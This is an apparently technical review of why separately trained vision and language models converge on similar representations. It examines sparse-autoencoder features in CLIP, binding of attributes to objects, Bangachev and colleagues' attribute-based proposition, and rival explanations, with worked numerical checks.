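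Features like these are rare, though, at about one in a thousand. This is partly because the early layers had hardly any active features, and partly because WordNet groups things by kind, while many attributes are shared by distantly related kinds. Suppose a feature for stripes responds to zebras, tigers and clownfish. The smallest group that contains all three is the vertebrates, which make up hundreds of ImageNet's classes, so the feature's coverage would be about 1%. Olson and colleagues found many features that respond to a large number of dissimilar classes. Some of these could be attributes and others could be meaningless, but coverage doesn't distinguish between them.

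Pach and colleagues tried a similar test with the biological classification of species. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries, on photographs of living things. The sizes of the nested groups matched the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the collection. The later features were more specialised, but they matched these ranks only loosely. The average rank shared by the images that most activated the features went from 3.3 for the first group to 4.1 for the last, with a dip to 2.9 at the second. If the features had matched the ranks, it would have gone from 1 to 5.

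None of these tests covers parts of objects, such as wheels. Lim and colleagues developed a sparse autoencoder variant called PatchSAE, which shows where in an image a feature is active. If someone has marked the wheels in the images, researchers can use it to tell whether a feature responds to a wheel or to the whole car.

### Steering with visual features

A feature's label is more convincing if changing the feature has the expected effect on the model's output. Pach and colleagues tested this with LLaVA, which passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. They put an SAE between the two and changed one feature without changing the language model. In one test, they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they amplified a feature they had labelled "pencil", the poem first took on attributes of pencils and then became entirely about pencils. When they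 suppressed a "knife" feature, LLaVA first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still described the strawberries and the cutting board.

They also measured the effect of steering over many features. They asked LLaVA to describe an image in one word, and used CLIP to compare this word with the images that most activated the feature. On this measure, a correct class name has an average similarity of 0.283 to an image of its class, and a random name has 0.185. Steering raised the similarity from 0.21 to 0.26, which is from about a quarter to about three quarters of the way between random and correct. So the features affect how LLaVA describes an image. One weakness is that the features came from CLIP, which was also used to score the result.

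Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, estimated how many features one can name from their effect on CLIP's output. They set one feature at a time to a very high value and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A feature counted as steerable if its score was above 0.10, roughly the score of a feature that spreads its effect evenly over ten words. Of 12,000 features in one of CLIP's last layers, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and about 100 moved all the probability to one word. One feature raised only "dragon", while another spread its effect over "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue", and seems to represent helicopters.

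The other 89% may still be meaningful, since some may have no effect alone and others may represent something the vocabulary has no word for. But a feature can also pass without having a single meaning, for instance if it raises both "carrot" and "organization". Features reached about 11% of the vocabulary and single coordinates about 1%, but this advantage is less impressive because the dictionary has 64 times as many features as the layer has coordinates.

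Features can also be useful without names. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that steering CLIP with SAE features, without any labels, improved its classification accuracy on three image collections. The gains were smaller for a larger version of CLIP, which was already more accurate.

### Do SAEs separate objects from attributes?

Joseph and colleagues looked for attribute features using images that people had labelled. They split the images into those with and without an attribute, and selected the features that were more active on average for the images with it. They did this for blond hair in portraits, land or water behind birds, and words written on a picture. To test the selection, they set these features to zero in tasks where the attribute misleads CLIP. For example, CLIP tends to misjudge some people's gender because of their hair colour, and may label a photograph "tiger"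 if someone has written that word on it.

| Property removed | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Gender, accuracy for the worst group | 77.8% | 81.1% |
| Land or water background | Type of bird, accuracy for the worst group | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| Written words | Accuracy on three sets of misleading images | 66%, 63%, 54% | 72%, 67%, 79% |

The SAE clearly has some information about these attributes in separate features. But the gain for backgrounds was tiny, and accuracy for the worst group reached only 36.6%, even when the researchers accepted slightly lower accuracy for other groups. For written words, the researchers used 495 features, including some they added because their directions were similar to those of the features first selected. One attribute in the table of objects and attributes may therefore correspond to hundreds of features in a real dictionary,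 and two SAEs could divide it up differently.

CLIP's representations seem to contain the attributes themselves. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) averaged CLIP's vectors for all images with a given attribute, such as those with something red or those with a sphere. An image's similarity to the "red" and "sphere" averages was enough to predict whether it contained a red sphere, with an average precision of up to 0.97 out of 1. But computing these averages requires labels, which an SAE doesn't have. An earlier paper, *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?* (2022), found that CLIP was good at recognising composite concepts, but that a model trained to build them from CLIP's simpler concepts often relied on the wrong ones.

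The evidence so far suggests that SAEs find objects, attributes and mixtures of the two, but nobody has measured the proportions. The proportions depend on the settings, since an SAE with few active features or a very large dictionary can favour combinations such as "red car".

The features that matter most for alignment may be among those that recur most reliably across training runs. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five SAEs with different seeds on SigLIP2, a CLIP-like model. Each SAE had 4,096 features, but 512 of them accounted for 99% of the total activation. When features from different runs were matched as closely as possible, their average cosine similarity was 0.16 across all features but 0.92 for those 512. A feature for an attribute that many objects share should be active often,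 so it should be more likely to recur than a feature for one rare kind of object.

It is less clear that images have few attributes. In Joseph and colleagues' SAEs, a single image patch activated 300–700 features, compared with 20–50 for a token in GPT-2. The SAEs had different sparsity penalties, so the comparison isn't exact. But if representing a patch really takes hundreds of features, it is much harder for all their directions to be nearly perpendicular.

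### The binding problem

Even a perfect set of attribute features would leave something out. Take a picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere. Its attributes are "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere". A picture of a blue cube beside a red sphere has exactly the same four attributes, so if a representation is the sum of its attributes' directions, the two pictures have the same representation:

(red + cube) + (blue + sphere) = (blue + cube) + (red + sphere)

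Working out which attributes belong to the same object is called *binding*. Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, using pictures of two objects, but their test also required CLIP to recognise new combinations of attributes. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested binding alone in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They gave CLIP a picture of two objects, its correct caption, and the same caption with the attributes swapped. CLIP did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, preferring the correct caption 56% of the time for simple shapes and 50–51% for two sets of computer-generated animals.

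This result suggests that CLIP reduces a scene to a list of attributes. But when Koishigarina and colleagues looked at the picture vectors and the text vectors separately, they found that both contain the missing information. They trained linear probes to answer questions such as "what colour is the cube?" for scenes with two objects:

| Source of the vectors | Accuracy, pictures | Accuracy, text |
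|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 96% | 100% |
| Encoders trained only to list the attributes present | 66% | 85% |
| Guessing among all eight colours | 12% | 12% |

The 12% baseline is too low, because a probe that detects only which two colours are in the scene can pick one at random and be right about half the time. CLIP's results are also far above 50%. The second row is more surprising, because these encoders' training rewarded only a list of attributes, yet the text encoder's vectors still revealed which colour went with which shape most of the time. So a network can retain binding even when its training doesn't reward it.

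In crowded scenes, accuracy for pictures fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, while accuracy for text stayed above 80%. Another experiment tested whether a linear classifier could use CLIP's picture vectors to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. This is weaker evidence of binding, because counting would be enough: the number of red objects equals the number of cubes unless there is a red sphere, which adds one. A classifier could therefore succeed with a representation that only adds up attributes, if it were precise enough. That would not work in the two-object test, where the swapped scenes have identical counts.

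CLIP fails to match pictures with captions even when both contain the information about which attributes belong to which objects, apparently because its two encoders represent that information differently. Koishigarina and colleagues found that the probes for pictures and for text pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine of 0.09–0.20. When they trained a single linear map on the text vectors, using swapped captions as wrong answers and leaving CLIP itself unchanged, CLIP chose the right caption 94–97% of the time. The gains were smaller on more realistic images and captions, with accuracy rising from 62% to 74% in one test with swapped words. CLIP's training probably did little to align how the two encoders represent binding, because a list of attributes is usually enough to tell a picture's caption from those of other pictures.

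### How a vector can represent which attributes belong together

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied how CLIP represents binding. They estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contain it. The sum of two object vectors approximated the vector for a scene with both objects well. For scenes of animals, the sum explained 75% of the variance in CLIP and 78% in DINOv2, compared with 47% in a network with random weights. When they subtracted one object's vector from a scene's vector and added another's, probes read the edited scene correctly 94–99% of the time.

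DINOv2 was trained without captions, so its result suggests that these models generally represent a scene as the sum of its objects. Separately trained models could therefore share this way of representing scenes.

But a sum of objects only preserves binding if each object's vector is more than the sum of its attributes. If "red cube" were exactly "red" plus "cube", the two scenes would be identical again. The information must be in what is left over when we subtract the attributes, which depends on the combination. A multiplication provides such a term. Suppose red is 1 and blue is −1, and a cube is 1 and a sphere is −1:

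| | Colour | Shape | Colour × shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue sphere | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Both together** | **0** | **0** | **2** |
| Blue cube | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Red sphere | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Both together** | **0** | **0** | **−2** |

Only the third column differs between the two scenes. The rule also works for combinations that a model has never seen, because it only needs the values for the colour and the shape. Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial scenes and found that when the training data included enough different combinations, the models learned multiplicative rules of this kind and could bind new combinations. CLIP does not seem to have such a rule. A simple neural network could not predict CLIP's object vectors from the objects' attributes, and the researchers conclude that CLIP in effect memorises combinations. If the image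 encoder and the text encoder memorise them separately, there is no reason to expect their vectors for new combinations to match.

### An object as its set of attributes

Bangachev and colleagues represent each input by a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes it has. This raises no binding problem for a picture of one object, since all the attributes belong to it. But two pictures with the same colours and shapes in different pairings get the same list, and therefore the same signal that all models are supposed to share. The model could still give the two pictures different vectors through the attributes' weights or the error term, but neither is meant to represent which colour belongs to which shape.

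The table could also include features for combinations, such as "red cube". With 10 colours and 1,000 kinds of object, it would need up to 10,000 columns for combinations, in addition to the 1,010 for the attributes. It would still need the attribute columns, because without them a red cube and a red sphere would have no features in common. Each object would also have more active features, which again makes it harder to keep the directions nearly perpendicular.

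CLIP's failure also supports the explanation of alignment in one respect. Its picture and text vectors mostly share the list of attributes, while each encoder represents the arrangement in its own way. If this is also true of separately trained models, they should agree on which scenes contain similar things but not on finer distinctions, which is roughly what nearest-neighbour measurements show. In a collection of a thousand photographs, few scenes differ only in which object has which attribute, so ignoring binding would reduce the overlap between models' nearest neighbours only slightly. Among millions, there are many more such near-matches, which may be one reason the overlap falls so far.

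The evidence on separately trained models is mixed, however. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* reports that alignment between language and vision models collapses when captions are scrambled. A scrambled caption still lists the same attributes, so the collapse suggests that the models share more than a list of attributes, unless the unnatural text alone caused it.

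## From shared attributes to shared neighbours

If models represent an item as a sum of attribute directions, we can calculate how similar two items should be in each model. Bangachev and colleagues do this with a single formula, and prove that under certain conditions, items that share many attributes must be close together. Real models don't meet these conditions, but the explanation could still be roughly right.

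### One formula for every model

The representation of an item X is

f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M) + η

- Z(X) is the item's row in the table of objects and attributes, a list of m zeros and ones. It depends only on the item, so it is the same for all models.
- M lists the strength that the model gives to each attribute of this item. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so Z ⊙ M keeps the strengths of the attributes that the item has and sets the others to zero.
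- A is the model's dictionary, with one direction of length 1 for each attribute.
- η (the Greek letter eta) is the part of the representation that the weighted sum misses.

M, A and η all depend on the model's architecture and training. Models therefore agree because of Z and disagree because of everything else. The formula by itself excludes nothing, since η could be the entire vector, so Bangachev and colleagues add some assumptions:

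1. Every representation has length 1.
2. Each item has k attributes, and k is far smaller than m.
3. The inner product of any two directions in the dictionary lies between −c and c. The number c is the coherence, and it is much smaller than 1/k.
4. Every attribute that an item has gets a strength between φ/√k and Φ/√k.
5. The length of η is almost always at most e, which is no larger than 1.

The √k is there because k perpendicular directions, each with strength 1/√k, add up to a vector of length 1. If all strengths are equal, φ and Φ can both be about 1. The fifth assumption is the main one, because when e is small it amounts to the linear representation hypothesis.

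### What makes two items similar

The inner product of two representations splits into three parts:

1. Write each representation as f = s + η, where s is the weighted sum of directions. Then ⟨f₁, f₂⟩ = ⟨s₁, s₂⟩ + ⟨f₁, η₂⟩ + ⟨f₂, η₁⟩ − ⟨η₁, η₂⟩.
2. Multiply out ⟨s₁, s₂⟩. Each of the k directions in one sum meets each of the k directions in the other, which gives k² products.
3. If both items have an attribute, its direction meets itself, with an inner product of 1. With n shared attributes, these products add up to between φ²n/k and Φ²n/k.
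4. When two different attributes meet, the product is at most cΦ²/k in size. There are at most k² of these cross terms, so together they are at most kcΦ².
5. The inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The terms with η therefore add up to at most 2e + e², which is at most 3e.

The similarity of two items is therefore the contribution of their shared attributes, plus or minus a margin of

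B = kcΦ² + 3e

Suppose each item has four attributes, each with a strength of 0.5. If two items share three attributes, those attributes contribute 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to their similarity. If they share one, it contributes 0.25. With a coherence of 0.02, the cross terms add or subtract at most 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.08, so the first pair has a similarity between 0.67 and 0.83, and the second between 0.17 and 0.33. Two models could have completely different dictionaries, one in 768 dimensions and the other in 3,072, and the first pair would still be more similar in both.

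There is little room for further error. If η can be up to 5% of a vector's length, the margin grows by 0.15, and the two ranges become 0.52–0.98 and 0.02–0.48. At 6% the ranges overlap, so the ranking is no longer certain.

### Proposition 1

The proposition of Bangachev and colleagues says that items with enough attributes in common are close together, and that items that are close enough have at least some attributes in common. If B is at most 1, then for any positive number γ:

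- If n ≥ (2k/φ²)(B + γ/2), then ⟨f₁, f₂⟩ ≥ B + γ.
- If ⟨f₁, f₂⟩ ≥ B + γ, then n ≥ kγ/Φ².

Both halves follow from the split. In the first half, the shared attributes contribute at least φ²n/k, which is at least 2B + γ, and the other terms subtract at most B, so the similarity is at least B + γ. In the second half, the other terms contribute at most B to the similarity, so the shared attributes contribute at least γ.

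In the example without error, B is 0.08. If items count as neighbours when their similarity is at least 0.5, γ is 0.42. The first half then applies when n is at least 2.32, so all items that share three or four attributes are neighbours. The second half implies that neighbours share at least 1.68 attributes, so items that share one or none are not neighbours. Items that share exactly two may or may not be neighbours, depending on the model. Bangachev and colleagues describe the neighbourhood as "nearly determined" by the number of shared attributes, which is accurate for this example.

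The proposition is about one model at a time, but one can chain its two halves to get from one model to another. Suppose that both models have the same φ, Φ and B. If two items have a similarity of s in the first model, their similarity in the second is at least

(φ/Φ)²(s − B) − B

If all attributes are equally strong and B = 0.08, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 in one model has a similarity of at least 0.64 in the other. But if the strongest attributes are three times as strong as the weakest, with the same B, the guaranteed minimum is zero, because the attributes the pair shares could all be strong in the first model and weak in the second.

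### Near and distant pairs

Bangachev and colleagues argue that their model explains why models agree about close neighbours more than about the overall arrangement of items. To see how this could happen, imagine 1,000 items that each have 4 attributes, drawn at random from a stock of 100. For any given item, on average:

| Attributes in common | Number of other items | Similarity, with a coherence of 0.02 |
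|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 7 | at least 0.42 |
| One | 146 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| None | 846 | −0.08 to 0.08 |

The seven closest items are the same in every model. The other three in each model's list of ten come from the 146 items that share one attribute, and which three they are depends on the model's dictionary. The order of the 846 items that share nothing depends entirely on the dictionary. Scores that rank all pairs, such as representational similarity analysis, would therefore reflect a great deal of arbitrary ordering.

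However, small cross terms alone can't explain why the link between capability and alignment mostly disappears under CKA, which gives the most weight to large similarities, but remains under nearest-neighbour overlap. If the inner products between directions have random signs, the cross terms typically come to about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a single shared attribute, so CKA would stay close to 1. Bangachev and colleagues also point to differences in strength and to random error, which can have larger effects. But these can also change an item's nearest neighbours, as the two sets of weights for the Golden Gate Bridge did.

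### Do real models meet the conditions?

Bangachev and colleagues give measurements to support the assumptions, but they don't put the numbers into the proposition. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, do that.

For the coherence, Bangachev and colleagues plot the average size of the inner products between the directions in each model's autoencoder. For autoencoders with 16,384 features and k = 128, trained on COCO, these averages are roughly 0.02 to 0.04. If Φ is 1, using these averages as c puts kcΦ² between 2.6 and 5.1, but the whole margin B may be at most 1. These values of kcΦ² are too low, because the assumption is about the largest inner product, not the average. A dictionary of this size has 134 million pairs of directions, and some will overlap far more than average.

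A smaller k helps, but not enough. Among the 30 representations tested, the best case is Llama-3.2-3B, which has the most dimensions, with the k of 32 used for text. Any set of 16,384 directions in 3,072 dimensions has a coherence of at least about 0.016, so kcΦ² is at least 0.52 if Φ is 1.

The plot also shows lower averages for models with more dimensions, which Bangachev and colleagues take as evidence that these models have room for better-separated attributes. But the average also falls with dimension for random directions. The inner product between two random directions in d dimensions has an average size of about 0.8/√d, which is 0.029 for 768 dimensions and 0.014 for 3,072. The plotted averages are close to this range, so they are weak evidence that the dictionaries differ from random directions.

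The error e is also too large. With k = 32 and 8,192 features, the residuals (what the autoencoders fail to rebuild) on COCO range from 0.17 for a text embedding model to 0.45 for the image model BEiT-Large. Bangachev and colleagues call these residuals small, but don't define them. If they are relative lengths, 3e ranges from 0.50 to 1.36 and exceeds 1 for 10 of the 12 image encoders. If they are shares of the squared length, e is their square root, and 3e exceeds 1 for all 30 representations.

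The autoencoders in Bangachev and colleagues' main comparison of sparse codes with dense representations have smaller residuals because they have 16,384 features and, for the image models, k = 128. The residuals are 0.26 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.27 for DINOv2-Base. Even if these are lengths, 3e is about 0.8 for both models, which leaves only 0.2 for the coherence term. With Φ = 1 again, that term is at least 0.52 for Llama and at least 4.5 for DINOv2.

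The condition that B be at most 1 is too lenient. Two items can't share more than k attributes, so the first half of the proposition can apply to a pair only if B is below φ²/2. For the coherence term alone, kc must be below (φ/Φ)²/2, so the condition is much stricter when strengths vary widely.

Bangachev and colleagues report the 5th and 95th percentiles of the strengths, and the ratio between the two is 9.3 for Llama and 7.8 for DINOv2 in these settings. If we ignore the most extreme tenth of the strengths and use these ratios for Φ/φ, kc must be below 0.006 for Llama and 0.008 for DINOv2. The actual values are at least 90 times too large for Llama and about 550 times too large for DINOv2. (The heading of their table gives the values as √k × M, but they shrink with k as M itself would. The ratios are the same either way.)

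### The typical case

The guarantee fails because it allows for the worst case, in which all the cross terms have the same sign. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel. With strengths of 1/√k, each of the k² cross terms is about c/k in size, so their sum is typically about k × c/k = c, which doesn't depend on the number of attributes. For DINOv2-Base, the cross terms then add up to about 0.035 instead of 4.5.

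The same applies to the error. If η has a length of 0.27 and points in a random direction in 768 dimensions, its inner product with another representation is typically about 0.27/√768, or 0.01.

Two images that share 64 of their 128 attributes would then have a similarity of about 0.5, give or take 0.04, clearly higher than the roughly 0.08 for two images that share 10. But each extra shared attribute adds only 1/128, or about 0.008, so a difference of four or five shared attributes is no larger than the typical cross terms. Different models should therefore place items that share many attributes close together, but order an item's closest neighbours differently. This is roughly what Koepke and colleagues found when they enlarged the pool to millions of items.

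The signs may not be random, though. A model may well give "dog" and "wolf" directions that point partly the same way. A picture of a dog and a picture of a wolf would then be similar even if they shared no attributes. If language and vision models both learn such relations, their alignment would increase. But the agreement would then come partly from the dictionaries, which Bangachev and colleagues classify as a source of bias. A table of zeros and ones would also not describe everything the models share. An average over all pairs of directions can't rule this out, since closely related attributes make up only a small fraction of the pairs.

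The residuals may not be random either. If an autoencoder misses a rare attribute, the residuals of all items with that attribute have something in common.

### The same attributes in pictures and captions

The experiments don't follow the assumption that a photograph and its caption have the same list Z. Bangachev and colleagues allow 32 active features for text models, 64 for jointly trained models and 128 for image models, because an image contains more information than a one-sentence caption. This is sensible, but it means that the photograph's list has more ones than the caption's, so the two can't be identical.

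Attributes missing from captions can by themselves cause a lot of disagreement between language and vision models. Suppose every scene has eight attributes, and a caption mentions each with a probability of one half. An attribute that two scenes share is in both captions only a quarter of the time. If two scenes share six attributes, there is an 18% chance that their captions have none in common. If they share only two, there is still a 44% chance that their captions have at least one in common. A language model given these captions would therefore often rank the pairs differently from a vision model given the scenes, even with perpendicular directions and no error. This fits the finding that alignment rises with longer captions.

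### Width, data and objectives

Bangachev and colleagues also use their model to explain which models align best. Models with the same training objective should align more because the objective influences M and A. Wider models should align more because their coherence is lower, and models trained on more data should align more because their error is smaller.

Gröger and colleagues explain the effect of width differently, attributing much of the rise in CKA to chance. Bangachev and colleagues object that the chance explanation relies on matrices of independent random numbers, whereas real representations are highly structured. But the correction Gröger and colleagues use shuffles each model's real representations. If wider models aligned better because their attributes were better separated, the trend should remain after the correction, and under CKA it mostly doesn't.

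Bangachev and colleagues predicted the alignment of all 435 pairs of representations from properties such as size, width, year of release and amount of training data. For each pair, they took the smaller of the two models' amounts of training text, and did the same for images. Alignment was higher when these amounts were larger, which they interpret as a sign of smaller error. But Llama was trained on no images and DINOv2 on no text, so both amounts are zero for that pair, however much data each model had. The result therefore isn't evidence that more data improves alignment between a model trained only on text and one trained only on images. Their comparison of common and rare words tests the error term more directly, but it covers only models that process text.

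### Rival explanation: a common reality

In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) assume more generally that images and text both come from a space of abstract objects, which they call reality. Producing an image or a text from one of these objects can lose information or involve chance.

Their main result is about a consequence of alignment rather than its cause. It concerns *stitching*, in which one takes the first part of one model, adds a linear map, and continues with the second part of another model. The error of the combined model is at most

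(√R + κ√D)²

where R is the second model's own error, and D is the average squared error when one predicts its representations from the first model's with a linear map. The number κ is the most by which the rest of the second model can magnify a difference. With R = 0.09, D = 0.04 and κ = 1, the stitched model's error is at most 0.25. The converse doesn't hold, as models can be easy to stitch without being closely aligned. A linear map can undo a stretch that changes all the cosines.

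Bangachev and colleagues object that this framework is too abstract to make concrete experimental predictions, and they present their table of objects and attributes as a more specific version of the common reality. The objection seems fair, since the framework does not imply that D is small for two models of the same reality. But the framework has one advantage for comparing photographs with captions, which is that it allows each to lose different information, while the attribute model gives both the same list Z.

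### Rival explanation: co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues suggested that models converge on a table of how often things occur together. The entries are *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = ln [P(x, y) / (P(x)·P(y))]

If two things each occur in 1% of scenes, and both occur in 0.5% of scenes, their PMI is ln(0.005/0.0001) = 3.9. If they were independent, it would be 0. In some versions of contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, a model with no limits on its representations reaches the lowest loss when the inner product of every two items equals their PMI plus a constant. If things occur together equally often in pictures and in text, models trained this way on each would end up with the same similarities.

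Bangachev and colleagues raise several objections:

- Things may not occur together equally often in different datasets, or in images and text.
- Representations have at most a few thousand dimensions, while the table covers billions of items. The inner products can match the table only if it has a much simpler structure than its size suggests, and they know of no evidence that it does.
- Some tables are impossible to reproduce with inner products. "River" may often occur with "bank", and "bank" with "loan", while "river" and "loan" hardly ever occur together. But if two points are both very close to a third, they can't be far from each other.
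- CLIP and similar models also learn a scaling factor during training (the *temperature*), which changes the best solution.
- It is less clear why language models, or image models trained in other ways, should converge on PMI at all.

The last objection is the most serious for separately trained models like Llama and DINOv2. The first objection applies equally to the attribute model, since attributes that are common in photographs may be rare in text. The objections about dimensions and impossible tables count against an exact match, but alignment doesn't require one. Two models that approximated the same table as well as their dimensions allowed could still agree with each other.

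The two explanations are also compatible. Bangachev and colleagues mention that other researchers have used convergence to PMI to explain parallel word differences, so co-occurrence might be why models learn attribute directions.

### Rival explanation: training selects one solution

In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) look for the cause in the training method. They explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix.

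A network that has to copy two numbers, x₁ and x₂, can multiply them by a and b in its hidden layer and divide by a and b in its output layer. It works equally well for any nonzero a and b, but the similarities between items in the hidden layer depend on a and b. For the items (1, 1) and (1, −1), the cosine is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²), which is 0 if a equals b and 0.6 if a is twice b. Two networks can therefore solve the same task perfectly without being aligned, and Ziyin and Chuang show that almost all solutions are unaligned in this sense.

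Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, chooses among these solutions. It calculates each correction to the weights from a small random batch of data. If the correct answers contain some random noise, the corrections never stop completely, and training drifts towards solutions where they are small. In the example, with equal variation in both inputs and equal noise in both answers, the average squared size of the corrections is proportional to

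a² + b² + 1/a² + 1/b²

This is smallest when a and b are both 1, so the cosine is 0. Suppose a second network receives x₁ at double the size. The same calculation gives equal scales in its hidden layer, so its cosine is also 0, and the two networks align even though their inputs differ.

The theorem generalises this to networks of different widths and depths. Every layer of one network ends up aligned with every layer of the other, up to a rotation and a change of scale. The two networks may receive different versions of the data, as long as each version is an invertible linear transformation of the other.

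Ziyin and Chuang also list what destroys this perfect alignment. One cause is *weight decay*, a common technique that penalises large weights. If weight decay alone selects the solution in the example, the cosine is 0 in the first network and 1/3 in the second. Training in infinitely small steps also prevents perfect alignment, because the result then depends on the starting weights. Giving the networks different target outputs, or inputs that each contain information the other lacks, prevents it too. It also fails if training stops at a poor solution or can't reach the aligned one in steps of practical size.

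A language model and an image model have different targets, and captions and photographs each contain information that the other lacks. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the alignment between these models, though a weaker version might. Bangachev and colleagues also object that if all layers are the same up to rotation and scale, the whole network is equivalent to a single layer, so the theorem leaves out what depth contributes. They mention a related account by Guth, Ménard and Mallat (2024), which assumes that the weights of trained models are independent samples from the same distribution. It isn't obvious how that would apply to two models with different architectures.

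Despite these limits, the copying network shows a gap in the attribute model. The network's two inputs could be two attributes, with a and b as their strengths. Shared attributes can produce shared neighbours only if training also gives those attributes similar strengths across models, and the attribute model doesn't explain why training would do so.

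## Why sparsity could raise measured alignment

For most pairs of models that Bangachev and colleagues tested, the sparse codes had a higher nearest-neighbour overlap than the dense representations they came from. They take this as evidence that the models share attributes. But an SAE also separates overlapping directions, subtracts an average, discards whatever it can't reconstruct, and changes how much each feature counts. Any of these changes could raise nearest-neighbour overlap, and some could do so even if the features didn't correspond to attributes.

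### Separating mixed features

Two models with the same attributes can disagree about neighbours because their attribute directions overlap in different ways. Suppose two models each fit three attributes into two dimensions:

| | Tourist attraction | Transit infrastructure | Open water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Model B | (1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, −0.8) |

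A famous chapel has only the first attribute, a lake has only the third, and a famous bridge has the first two. The bridge is therefore at (1.6, −0.8) in model A and (0.2, 0.6) in model B. In model A, the chapel has a cosine of 0.89 with the bridge and −0.8 with the lake, so the bridge is nearer to it. In model B, the chapel has a cosine of 0.32 with the bridge and 0.6 with the lake, so the lake is nearer.

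In both models, there is only one way to write each item as a positive sum of at most two directions. An ideal SAE would therefore produce the same codes for both: (1, 0, 0) for the chapel, (1, 1, 0) for the bridge and (0, 0, 1) for the lake. The chapel's cosine similarity would then be 0.71 with the bridge and 0 with the lake in both models.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, give the general formula. If z₁ and z₂ are the attribute lists of two items, the inner product of their representations is

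z₁ᵀ G z₂

where G is the table of inner products between the model's directions. Turning all the directions together changes every coordinate but leaves G and the neighbours as they were. Models A and B disagree because their tables differ. The inner product of "tourist attraction" and "transit infrastructure" is 0.6 in one and −0.8 in the other.

They also calculate how much this can lower alignment. If two models mix the same n uncorrelated features at random into m dimensions, their CKA is about m/(m + n). With 16,384 features, that is 0.04 for 768 dimensions and 0.2 for 4,096, even though the models share every feature. In simulations, two models that shared only some of their features could score higher than two that shared all of them, if the second pair represented its features in fewer dimensions.

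Real models are far from this extreme. With long captions, Koepke and colleagues measured a corrected CKA of 0.82 between image and text models. So real models must have at least one property that the formula leaves out: their features are correlated, a few features dominate, or the models arrange their features in similar ways.

It also predicts that CKA rises with width, and Liu and colleagues suggest this as a reason larger models align better. However, Gröger and colleagues found that the rise in CKA mostly disappears after they correct for chance. Perhaps wider models also store more features, which would keep the ratio of dimensions to features about the same.

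### Does unmixing help in practice?

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) tests whether SAEs can recover alignment that superposition hides. Its main score, *soft matching*, pairs up the coordinates of two models to maximize the correlation within pairs. If each coordinate of one model represents a single feature and each coordinate of the other mixes n features equally, the best pairs have a correlation of 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features.

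They first trained small networks to store 64 artificial features in 8, 16 or 32 coordinates, using two random seeds for each size. The two networks of each size mixed their features differently. For nearly every coordinate, even the best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. The researchers then trained a separate SAE on each network and matched the SAE features instead. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 coordinates, and came close to 1 for the largest. It fell for the networks with 8 coordinates, probably because the two had few features in common.

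Results for real image models were mostly positive. Longon and colleagues compared two copies of the network ResNet50, trained from different seeds, and two copies of a vision transformer. SAE features matched better than coordinates in both transformer layers they tested and in a deep layer of ResNet50, but worse in a middle layer of ResNet50. They suggest that the middle layer's features are simpler and were already fairly separate, so the SAE's errors did more harm than good.

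Soft-matching scores probably overstate how much unmixing can improve neighbour overlap. If one model's representations are an exact rotation of another's, their coordinates may match poorly, but each input has the same neighbours in both. An SAE that undoes the rotation would greatly improve the soft-matching score but couldn't improve neighbour overlap.

Longon and colleagues also used linear regression, which can undo a rotation. One model's sparse codes generally predicted the other model's dense vectors better than the first model's dense vectors did. Sparse codes also improved predictions of people's brain responses to photographs, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. But predicting one model's codes from the other's codes worked worse than predicting dense vectors from dense vectors in all but one case, a pair of small networks. The researchers suspect this is because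 the errors of the two SAEs add up. This result is less encouraging for the explanation of alignment, because Bangachev and colleagues compare codes with codes.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar regression between DINO and CLIP's image encoder. For most pairs of layers, one model's sparse code predicted the other's vectors better than its dense vector did. This is weak evidence for unmixing, because they trained the two models' SAEs jointly, so that each model's code also had to rebuild the other model's vectors, which is almost what the test measures. The codes also had twice as many numbers as the dense vectors, which gave the regression more predictors.

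One of Bangachev and colleagues' results is hard to explain by unmixing alone. When they counted 100 neighbours instead of 10, sparse codes lowered the neighbour overlap. They attribute this to alignment being local, since 100 neighbours out of 1,000 items is not very local. But according to their theory, dense models disagree about distant items largely because their dictionaries differ, and sparse codes remove the overlaps between directions. Unmixing should therefore help at least as much with 100 neighbours as with 10.

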